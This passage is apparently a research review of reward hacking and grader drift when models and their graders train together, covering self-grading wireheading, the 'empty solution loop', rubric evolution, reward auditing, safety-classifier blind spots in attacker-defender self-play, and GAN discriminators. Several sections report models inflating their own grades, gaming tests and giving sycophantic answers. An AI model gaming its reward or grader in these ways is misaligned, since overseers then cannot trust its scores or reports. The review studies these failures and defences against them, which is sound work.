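In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the extreme case, where a model receives whatever grade it gives itself. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes rather than seek food.

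A model that can always award itself a grade of 1 has an incentive to do so. If honest grades average at most r, where r is less than 1, claiming the top grade every time earns at least 1 − r more on average, whatever the quality of the answers. The training also reinforced the text of the grade as well as the answer, so the model could learn directly to inflate its grades. A standard GRPO step that treats the verifier's scores as fixed numbers does not directly train grade inflation in this way.

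Africa and Ting compared three versions of the training. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded itself but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. The second and third used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

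When Llama-3.1-8B's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward soon reached about 0.95. The summaries scored about 0.05 on an outside measure of quality, compared with 0.20 when that measure set the reward. On average, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so removing them from the reward reduced the inflation but left more than half of it.

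The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary that uses different words can score well below 1. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between the two scales. The drop in ROUGE from 0.20 to 0.05 is firmer evidence because both scores are on the same scale. On arithmetic and classifying film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the models showed little or no inflation unless their grades determined the reward.

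Models did not always abandon the task when they inflated their grades. Mistral-7B graded itself too highly on arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of about 0.75. Both models are small by current standards, and each run repeated the same 100 examples over 500 rounds, so the experiment is more useful for isolating the effect of the incentive than for predicting how larger models would behave.

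### When the verifier is right and the policy collapses

True labels remove the reward for inflated grades, but not every harmful incentive. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model writes programs and also compares them in pairs. Test cases determine the rewards for both roles. As the writer, the model earns 1 if its program passes every test. As the verifier, it earns credit for giving high scores to correct programs and low scores to incorrect ones.

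Singh and colleagues warn that the two roles can still "collude". In what they call the "empty solution loop", the model starts to write empty or obviously wrong programs. It loses the reward for writing, but the verifier can easily identify the failures, and the same network receives the verifier's reward. The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so that the model gets no reward for recognising a pair of failures.

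The verifier can also earn reward without checking the programs by giving every one a score of 0.5. The true score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so if the reward falls in proportion to the error, a score of 0.5 always earns half the maximum. Singh and colleagues therefore give credit only for scores within 0.2 of the true score.

The empty solution loop is the reverse of always-yes collapse. The verifier correctly rejects bad programs, so its false-accept rate is low and its scores match the truth. A developer who monitored only the verifier's accuracy would see an improvement, but one who also tracked the share of programs that pass the tests would see the failure immediately.

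With both remedies in place, joint training made the model better at writing programs as well as judging them. After 150 steps, its single-attempt success rate on three programming benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. The verifier was also more useful when it trained on the policy's latest programs than when it trained on a set of programs written beforehand, which supports the usual reason for updating a grader.

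### Drift without collusion

Shared parameters can cause problems even when the model's judgements play no part in the reward. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short programming problems. The reward was the share of unit tests that the model's program passed, minus a deduction for errors such as crashes.

In one version, the model learned only from this reward. The other added a second phase of training, which reused the same programs to teach the model to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed ones, with far more weight on the repairs. Both phases updated the same adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. The table compares the two versions after five rounds.

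| Measure | Test reward only | Test reward plus comparison and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in training | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| First-attempt success on HumanEval | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of programs used in training | about 180 tokens | 95 tokens |

HumanEval is a separate set of 164 programming problems, on which the original model had also scored 79.6 per cent. Measured by KL divergence, the second version moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the first did. After a sixth round, its pass rate in training reached 69.6 per cent, up from 59.3 per cent in the first round. Its HumanEval score was 77.4 per cent, still below the starting point. The average length had fallen from 185 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to 86.

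No grader became more lenient, although a rising training score and a falling outside score might suggest silent collusion. The unit tests set the reward throughout, and the model's own comparisons never affected it. The pass rate was not inflated by lenient grading, because the model's programs did pass more tests. The gain did not carry over to new problems, which Huang and colleagues call a transfer gap. If the researchers had looked only for disagreement between the tests and a trusted review of the same programs, they might have found nothing wrong.

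Batjargal and Tomuro call the problem "single-adapter policy drift". They suggest that the extra tasks moved the shared parameters away from ordinary programming, partly because a comparison requires only a one-letter answer. Their evidence for the drift is stronger than their evidence for its cause or its harm. They ran each version with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance, and the difference on HumanEval is about four problems. The second version also received more updates, and no comparison run had the same number. They therefore rely more on the KL divergence and the output length, which changed greatly and steadily. A developer can use those measures to notice that a model is changing in an unintended way, but not to identify silent collusion, because neither measure depends on whether a grader's verdicts are correct.

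### Successful runs and their outside labels

Self-grading has also outperformed a separate reward model. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network as both "player" and "referee" on three kinds of data. Some problems had answer keys. Other prompts came with several answers already ranked by preference, and the model earned reward for reproducing the ranking. The rest were open-ended prompts without labels, for which the model's scores of its own answers became the reward.

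The reward for judging is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs right and one wrong earns (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The model trained only on data with answer keys or known preferences for the first 100 steps, then began to reward itself.

When applied to Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for training with a separate reward model of a similar kind. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it scored 16.5 per cent against 12.1. Neither score depended on the model's own grades, because GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers and the AIME problems have an answer key.

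The referee needed the labelled preferences to judge well. Lu and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, which compares a model's preferences with known ones. It scored 62.4 when trained without preference data, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. It scored 84.7 when trained with preference data and self-graded prompts but no problems with answer keys. The separate reward model scored 83.6. The paper's headline score of 85.2 comes from a run without self-graded prompts, so it isn't evidence of how self-grading affects a judge. The 84.7 suggests that self-grading need not damage a judge that keeps learning from outside preferences.

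*Sci-CoE* used fewer labels but relied on a much larger outside model. Its policy answers scientific questions and also writes strategies for checking the answers. A fixed judge with 235 billion parameters carries out the checks. In the first stage, 4,000 questions with known answers determine the rewards for both roles. The second stage uses up to 30,000 unlabeled questions, and a solution earns more reward the more strategies it passes.

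A vague checking strategy can pass a wrong answer. In one example, a solution to a chemical engineering problem gave six plates for a separation column when the correct number was seven. A broad check of the steps accepted it, while a strategy that required an independent calculation rejected it. When the second stage rewarded only agreement, the model increasingly wrote similar, simplistic strategies, such as format checks. *Sci-CoE* therefore also rewards strategies that differ in meaning from one another but stay close to the topic.

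The full method raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 61.6 to 65.7 per cent, a gain of eight questions out of 198. Its scores rose by a little over one percentage point on both MMLU-Pro, a broader test, and UGPhysics, a test of undergraduate physics.

Removing the outside help reversed the improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 58.1 per cent without the labelled first stage and with the simpler reward for agreement, and 59.6 per cent when the policy, rather than the larger judge, carried out the checks. Both scores are below the starting point, but only by seven and four questions. Few labels were needed, since a version with 400 labelled questions scored slightly above the starting model on average across the three tests. The larger judge was also not enough by itself, because the policy again fell to 58.1 per cent when the judge scored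 solutions directly, without written strategies to follow.

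## Experiments on separate models and graders updated in turn

When the policy and the grader are separate networks, updating one does not change the other's parameters. They can still drift together, but this is hard to track in a language model because nobody can check every answer it might give. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, avoided this problem by building a world small enough to measure completely.

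### A toy with 4,096 outputs

The policy and the judge in Sarr's experiment are small neural networks. The policy outputs sequences of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge, although the judge's initial scores partly agree with it. The policy trains on the judge's scores, and the judge trains on the policy's outputs.

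Sarr calculated four quantities exactly after each round, in five runs with different random seeds. The true quality of the policy's outputs jumped in the first round and then hardly changed. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality fell, fastest at the beginning. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices, also dropped, and by the third round the policy was producing nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's average score kept rising until the end, so a developer who saw only that score would have thought the policy was steadily improving.

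This toy experiment, described on Sarr's personal website, uses only one kind of network and no language or prompts. Its numbers do not carry over to real systems, but it can separate causes that usually occur together. The table gives average results at the end of training, with quality measured on the experiment's own scale.

| Treatment of the judge | True quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
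|---|---|---|
| Updated every time (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slower updates plus correction from labelled outputs | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset at intervals to its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Corrected with direct access to true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The last row is an upper bound because it assumes the developer knows the true quality, in which case no judge would be needed. Updating the judge a tenth as often closed about half the gap between the baseline and this bound. Adding a periodic correction, based on true labels for a small random sample of outputs, closed about 60 per cent of the gap.

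Freezing the judge prevented drift but barely changed true quality, so drift alone cannot explain why the baseline stopped improving. Sarr attributes the plateau to drift combined with the early loss of variety, which leaves the policy with few new outputs to learn from. In this toy setup, a judge that changed slowly worked better than one that never changed or one that changed at every step.

Some of that advantage may be luck. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the others, and averaging several judges raised the mean mainly by preventing this. Avoiding one bad run could account for about half of the gain from slower updates. Sarr also tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 steps and reports the best result. The slower judge also trained less overall, so the benefit may come from the smaller total change rather than the slower pace.

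### Rubrics that follow the policy

The case for updating the grader is stronger in studies with language models. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, splits the grader into two models. One reads eight answers from the current policy and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for comparing them. The other, which stays frozen, checks each answer against the list. Training alternates between the policy and the model that writes the criteria.

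The rubric writer receives two rewards. The first gives each criterion v(1 − v), where v is the share of answers that meet it. This is highest when half the answers pass and zero when all of them do, so a rubric that passes everything earns nothing from it, unlike a self-grading model in always-yes collapse. But a useless criterion, such as whether an answer contains a warning, may earn as much as a useful one, such as whether the answer is safe, and reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged. The second reward accounts for which answers are better by requiring the same criteria to put a separate set of answers into their known order of quality. The rubric writer cannot see those answers while it writes.

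To test whether the grader needs fresh outputs, the researchers completed one full round and then continued training the rubric writer on answers from either the original policy or the updated one. The updated policy's answers improved it more, and the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. They then trained the updated policy further with either the old or the new rubric writer. The new one improved results on all four tests of open-ended writing, by more than the old one did.

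An outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored those tests. In the main comparison, the policy trained with DynamicRubric had a win rate of 67.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 58.5 for a policy trained with fixed rubrics from a much larger model. When GPT-4.1 rescored the same policies, the figures were 67.1 and 54.1. DynamicRubric also improved results on mathematics, science and programming tests with known answers, and a preference shared by language-model judges cannot explain those gains.

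The researchers also ran a live trial in WeChat Search, where people searched more and stayed longer with the new model than with the previous production model. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of updating the grader. Engagement is also a weak sign of quality, as it was for Meta's chat model.

It remains unclear how much the ranked answers matter. Without them, the rubric writer's average accuracy on six preference tests fell only from 58.1 to 56.9 per cent. But every version in this comparison trained on answers from the same unchanging policy, so the comparison could not reveal errors that accumulate as the two models adapt to each other. The paper warns that repeated training may amplify blind spots in the rubric writer and the frozen verifier.

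*EvoLM* uses no ranked answers from outside. Its rubric writer can, for example, be trained on pairs that rank a later answer above an earlier one, on the assumption that training has improved the policy. If the policy has become worse, these pairs wrongly rank its later answers higher. The frozen judge is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy and the rubric writer share a network by default, but a version with separate networks reached the same average score.

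The outside check was a set of twelve benchmarks, most of them with answer keys or programmed tests.

| Source of the training score | Average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model (Skywork) | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from an untrained writer | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer and policy trained in turn | 69.3% |

Most of the 9.6-point advantage over the reward model comes from using rubrics, since the advantage was 7.8 points with an untrained rubric writer. Alternating between training the two parts added only one point to the best result from training one and then the other. Alternating raised scores on six benchmarks and lowered them on six. The average gain came from a programming test and AlpacaEval, which a language model judges; across the other ten benchmarks, alternating did slightly worse.

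The same study partly tested update speed by switching training between the policy and the rubric writer every 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Averages ranged from 67.9 to 69.3 per cent, with no sign of collapse. Both parts always trained for the same number of steps, so this does not repeat Sarr's comparison. It shows that frequent switching need not cause the rapid failure seen in the toy experiment, at least when the judge applying the rubric stays frozen.

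### Testing a new grader before using it

Another way to limit drift is to treat each change to the grader as a proposal. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a grader made of criteria, scoring methods and rules for combining the results, which a fixed language model applies. After every five training steps, GPT-5.4 checks recent answers and their scores for problems, such as a trick that earns high scores or scores too similar to guide training, then proposes several revisions to the grader. The system rescores the same answers, usually to 12 prompts, with the old grader and each proposed one.

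A revised grader has to run successfully on every case and keep a minimum spread between scores. It must not reduce any of several measures of reliability, including resistance to bias and hacking, by 0.05 or more. If no revision qualifies, the old grader stays in use. At step 25 of one writing run, the system adopted stricter criteria that penalised placeholder text and unsupported details. The range of scores on the test cases widened from 0.27 to 0.29.

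These checks can catch a revision that makes scoring less useful, but they compare graders' scores with each other, not with ground truth. If the old and new graders miss the same problem, the revision can still pass. Li and colleagues therefore used two outside measures. Three language models from different developers judged the finished policies. Separate blind audits looked for forms of reward hacking that were chosen in advance and unknown to the model that designed the revisions.

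| Grader during training | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Rubric extended from current answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubric built from comparisons of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

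The third and fourth rows are earlier methods that also adapt their criteria to the policy's answers. In role-play, both produced more hacking and lower quality than the fixed rubric, so updating the grader does not by itself prevent hacking. Without the ability to reject revisions, EvoRS scored 1.8 points lower in role-play and 0.2 lower in writing.

Li and colleagues also took the final grader from a completed run and used it unchanged throughout a new one. The resulting model scored 60.6 on role-play quality, slightly lower than the starting model. The benefit therefore depended on changing the grader during training, perhaps because criteria that distinguish between answers late in training are less useful early on.

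### Training a model to find the grader's errors

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to recognise when a high score is undeserved, rather than revising the grader. The method begins with a frozen reward model and two opponents. The "Hacker" is a language model rewarded for high scores and for escaping detection. The "Auditor" is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, and uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

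The Auditor learns from good examples in human preference data and bad examples from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the method selects an answer as suspicious only if it scores above the answer people preferred and its activations do not differ from the rejected answer's in the way the preferred answer's do.

Once this contest is over, the Auditor also stays frozen, and an ordinary policy trains on

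adjusted reward = reward × Aᵞ

where A is the Auditor's probability and γ sets the severity of the penalty. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with a reward of 0.91 and a probability of 0.89 keeps a reward of 0.72. An exploitative answer with a reward of 0.89 and a probability of 0.21 keeps only 0.04. These are the average rewards and probabilities that Beigi and colleagues measured for the two kinds of answer, so the original rewards barely distinguished them.

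The results for Llama-3.1-8B include a comparison in which the researchers retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers and used no Auditor.

| Outcome | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
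| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The measures came from outside the reward model. The sycophancy test checked whether a model kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. GPT-4 identified programs that gamed their tests, and hidden tests measured whether programs worked. Retraining the reward model helped, but the Auditor helped more on every measure. Even with the Auditor, gaming was almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

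The Auditor misclassified 4 to 9 per cent of genuine and exploitative answers in the kinds of task it had trained on. It transferred fairly well between sycophancy and excessive length, with detection scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62, so an Auditor may miss exploits unlike those it has learned to detect.

The method also addresses reward hacking more directly than silent collusion. Beigi and colleagues warn that it may not suit a reward model that is still learning, and an update could change the activations the Auditor reads. A developer could retrain the Auditor, but it would then be another part of the loop to check.

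### Attackers, defenders and safety classifiers

In safety training, the two models that learn together are often an attacker, which writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and a defender, which learns to answer them safely. The grader is a third model, a safety classifier that judges which of the two succeeded. In many systems it stays fixed.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one network as both attacker and defender. An outside classifier, such as WildGuard, scores the exchange and is not trained. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains from a harmful answer. Some prompts are harmless, and the defender also loses reward for refusing those, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

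If the basic game reaches equilibrium, the defender provably gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, where "safe" means only that the reward model gives the answer a score of at least zero. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. If the defender's answer to some prompt scored below zero, the defender could do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee safety when the reward model's score is wrong.

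The attacker offers little protection either. If the classifier passes a harmful answer because it includes a warning, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. Training therefore steers the attacker away from such prompts and towards failures that the classifier can already detect. The defender is rewarded for the harmful answer, so the blind spot can persist even though the attacker and defender have opposite goals.

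Liu and colleagues report that, across 14 safety benchmarks, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95 per cent in models that had already had safety training. Unfamiliar prompts test whether the defence works outside self-play, but they can reveal the classifier's errors only if something other than the classifier judges the answers.

Other designs change the contest between attacker and defender but still depend on a judge. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses an external language model to rate harm from 1 to 5 according to written safety rules. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains the attacker and defender as separate networks and does not require one's gain to equal the other's loss.

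*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does update the classifier, called the evaluator. The attacker, the defender and the evaluator are trained in turn. The evaluator labels each of the defender's answers as unsafe, a simple refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 respectively. The evaluator trains on the latest exchanges, but the labels for this training come from votes among several outside models, so it does not train on its own verdicts.

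After ten rounds, the largest defender's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on AIR-Bench, a public test of model safety, and from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailbreakBench. GPT-5.2, which is separate from the evaluator, judged the attacker's success against other models. These results suggest that a safety classifier can learn during training without obvious collapse.

The evidence about the evaluator is weaker. Its accuracy rose on a fixed set of 3,000 answers, but Tan and colleagues kept only examples on which two automatic labelling methods agreed. This filtering removes many ambiguous cases, where a classifier is most likely to err. The answers also came from the original Qwen3-8B, not the trained defender. Counting false accepts among the defender's latest answers would test for silent collusion more directly.

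*Peer Pressure* (2026) separates the attacker's progress from the defender's more carefully. Its defender is a guard that filters prompts before they reach a frozen language model. An attack succeeds if it passes the guard and the model then gives a harmful answer. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 judge every result, and neither supplied the training reward. Llama Guard 3 is also independent of the data used for the defender's initial training.

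A low success rate against the current guard could mean that the guard has improved or that the attacker has stopped finding good attacks. The researchers therefore tested the attacker against opponents that did not change. The attacker improved during training, as its success rate against one fixed guard, WildGuard, rose from 12.4 to 27.8 per cent. The final attacker succeeded only 9.3 per cent of the time against the guard that had trained with it, so that guard had learned to resist its attacks.

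The guard also worked on attacks from outside the game. On 320 held-out requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 41.5 per cent without a guard to 7.2 per cent with it, according to HarmBench's classifiers. A guard that blocked every prompt would score zero on this measure, so a developer would also need to count how many harmless requests the guard refuses.

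## Evidence from generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have the longest record of outside checks on a grader trained together with its model. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, which learn to produce images, in 2014, well before researchers applied this kind of joint training to language. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, have since largely replaced GANs and become the leading image generators, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes.

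### The generator and the discriminator

A GAN has two neural networks. The generator, which is the policy, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator, which is the grader, sees both real and generated images and gives each a score D between 0 and 1, where a high score means "probably real". Both networks train on the same quantity:

average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

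Updates to the discriminator raise this quantity, and updates to the generator lower it. Training is meant to reach the point where the discriminator can do no better than guess and gives every image a score of 0.5.

If the discriminator were perfect, a score of 0.5 for every image would prove that the generator had succeeded. A perfect discriminator's score for an image would be the image's frequency among real images divided by the sum of its frequencies among real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones would score 0.75, and every image would score 0.5 only if the two collections matched exactly. An actual discriminator may score everything at 0.5 because the generator is excellent or because the discriminator cannot detect the generator's errors.

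The discriminator has an advantage over many graders of language models because its training labels always correctly mark images as real or generated. It never has to learn from its own judgments, and if it accepted everything, it would be wrong about every generated image. Shared errors still arise in GANs despite these labels.

### Why a discriminator can miss a lack of variety

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a discriminator of limited size can overlook a serious fault. If it has n parameters, a generator can bring the training objective within ε of its best value while producing only about

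n log n / ε²

different images. Doubling the size of the discriminator slightly more than doubles this number, and halving ε quadruples it.

The proof starts with a random sample of real images. If the sample is large enough, any one discriminator will give it nearly the same average score as it gives all real images. A network with n parameters can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms, so a sample somewhat larger than n is enough to make this true of every discriminator of that size at once. A generator that produced only the images in that sample would therefore get nearly the same average score as real images from all of them. Training the discriminator on more real images would not help, because the limit comes from its size.

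For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion images if we ignore an unknown constant. That is a tiny fraction of the combinations of face, expression, pose and lighting that photographs can show.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that training leads to it. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues in response that a discriminator designed for a particular family of generators can in principle prevent the loss of variety. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) extends the negative result to GANs with an added encoder, a network that converts images back into codes. Researchers had hoped that the encoder would force the system to learn more about the images, but the system can nearly satisfy the objective with an encoder that extracts little more than random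 noise.

### The birthday test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) gives a way to estimate how many different images a generator produces from a small sample, since nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images to count them. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator produces N different images equally often, a batch of about √N images is quite likely to contain a duplicate.

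The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 or so closest pairs.
3. Have a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If duplicates are common, the generator probably produces no more than about s² different images.

The person looks for near-duplicates, since two generated images rarely match in every pixel. A poor similarity measure will miss some near-duplicates and make the estimate too high, so Arora and Zhang treat their results as upper limits.

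The tests covered several kinds of GAN, including DCGAN, an early standard design, and ALI, which has an encoder. The Stacked GAN had the best score for image quality on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

| Generator and subject | Batch size at which duplicates become likely | Implied number of different images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | about 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
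| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |

"Likely" here means a chance of at least 50 per cent. The probability of a duplicate is roughly 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which gives about 115,000 different faces for DCGAN rather than the published 160,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90 per cent of the time, which implies about 89,000. The published figure is therefore a loose upper limit, and it is still below the total of about 200,000 photographs in the training set.

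When Arora and Zhang searched the training set for the images closest to a duplicate, they found clearly different pictures, so the generators had not simply memorised those photographs. A developer who tested only for copying would have found nothing wrong.

Arora and Zhang tested whether the discriminator was responsible by training DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, the largest about 64 times the smallest, while keeping the other settings fixed. The number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the theorem, although they call the experiment crude.

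The test can greatly underestimate N. A generator that produced one image 10 per cent of the time and never repeated any other would yield duplicates in batches of 20, though such a generator would plainly be faulty. The test also needs sharp images. With a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples, so the result was inconclusive.

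The birthday test estimates how much variety a generator's images have, but does not identify what is missing. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) uses a program that labels the objects in an image to compare real photographs of churches with generated ones. People, cars and fences took up less of the generated images than of the real ones. The generator left them out rather than drawing them badly, and the scenes looked complete without them, so a reviewer looking at one image at a time would be unlikely to notice. The comparison does not establish that the discriminator was at fault, because a generator that cannot draw people may omit them even if the discriminator penalises their absence.

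### Discriminators kept out of training

A more direct check is to train a second grader whose scores never reach the generator. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) did this with Wasserstein GANs in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*. Wasserstein GANs replace the discriminator with a "critic", and the difference between the critic's average scores for real and generated images estimates the distance between the two sets.

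Danihelka and colleagues trained an independent critic to separate generated images from a validation set, which the generator had not trained on, then used it to score training images and a separate set of test images. The generated images were much closer to the training images than to the test images, so the generators had overfitted by learning features of the particular training images that other real images did not share. Some generators gradually got worse on the validation set as training continued, and the researchers warn that looking at samples can be misleading.

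Danihelka and colleagues had a second outside measure, the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in a real image, because their generators could calculate the exact probability of any image. A model that treats every colour value as equally likely needs 8 bits. The deepest generator needed 4.27 when they trained it directly to make real images probable. Generators of the same design needed more than 8 after GAN training, although their faces looked more coherent. GAN training had concentrated them on a very narrow set of images with excessively correlated pixels. The critic missed this fault, which the second measure made obvious, and the researchers suggest that only a more powerful critic would recognise it.

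Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of joint training. They compared three discriminators:

- The original discriminator trained the generator in the usual way.
- The auxiliary discriminator learned alongside it from the same images and with the same objective, but started from different random parameters and had no influence on the generator.
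- The independent discriminator learned only after the generator was finished.

They repeated the experiment with the same generator design and original discriminators of different sizes, from 8 to 256 channels. Larger discriminators produced better generators, according to the auxiliary and independent discriminators and a standard measure of image quality. The original discriminator's score did not reflect this improvement on new images from CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, where it stayed around zero, the value a random discriminator would get. The score was more informative on faces, where it fell as the discriminators grew.

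The auxiliary discriminator is the most useful comparison because it could have the same design and training data as the original. When the original was small, the generator reduced its loss to zero, but the auxiliary discriminator could still tell the generator's images from real ones. This is probably because the generator kept adjusting to the weaknesses of the discriminator it trained against, and the auxiliary discriminator, which had a different starting point, did not have quite the same weaknesses.

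Yet Adlam and colleagues found no overfitting by the generator. They trained the GANs on half of the available images, and the generated images were about as close to the unused half as to the training half. This appears to contradict Danihelka and colleagues, but the two groups used different generators and training methods, so both may be right about their own systems. The finding also doesn't explain the gap between the discriminators, because a generator can avoid copying its training images and still adapt too closely to its grader. Adlam and colleagues accept that the gap "could be viewed as a type of overfitting".

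This comparison does not show whether the original discriminator became worse or the generator merely stayed ahead of it. To find out, a developer would need to rescore an anchor set, as with language models.

Borrowing graders from other training runs takes less compute. In *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs*, Müller, Klein and Weinmann (2019) used the critic from each of several GANs to score images from all the other generators. They compared each critic's distance estimate for these images with its estimate from its own training. A critic whose estimate is much smaller for the unfamiliar images has learned to recognise mainly the generator it trained with. The paper uses the results to rank critics, but the same scores could show whether a generator does well only with its own critic.

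### When the outside measure has the same fault

The standard measure of image quality that Adlam and colleagues used is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It relies on Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection called ImageNet. The network converts every image into 2,048 numbers, called features. FID summarises the features of the real images by their mean μ and covariance Σ, does the same for the generated images, and calculates

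FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

where r stands for real, g (printed here as ₉) for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. No generator trains on FID directly, so it looks like an independent judge.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found a large blind spot in FID. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. When Inception-V3 processes a portrait, it responds to ImageNet objects in the image, such as a seat belt or a bow tie, and FID on faces is most sensitive to areas outside the face.

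To measure the consequences, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without improving the generator. They took faces from the GAN StyleGAN2 and used Inception-V3 to find the most likely ImageNet class of each. They then discarded images until the generated set contained as many "seat belts", "bow ties" and so on as the real set. In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 faces and chose 50,000 of them to minimise FID. After each selection, they recalculated the distance with features from three other networks.

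| Network that supplies the features | Trained to recognise ImageNet classes | Change after matching classes | Change after optimised selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Yes | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | No | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | −0.7% | −4.3% |

A real improvement in the faces should have lowered all four distances substantially. ResNet-50 is a different network from Inception-V3, but it learned the same classes, so its distance also showed most of the false improvement that came from matching them. A fall of 66 per cent would normally be a major and visible advance, but the selected faces were not clearly better. Images with visible flaws were about as common among those the optimisation favoured as among those it avoided.

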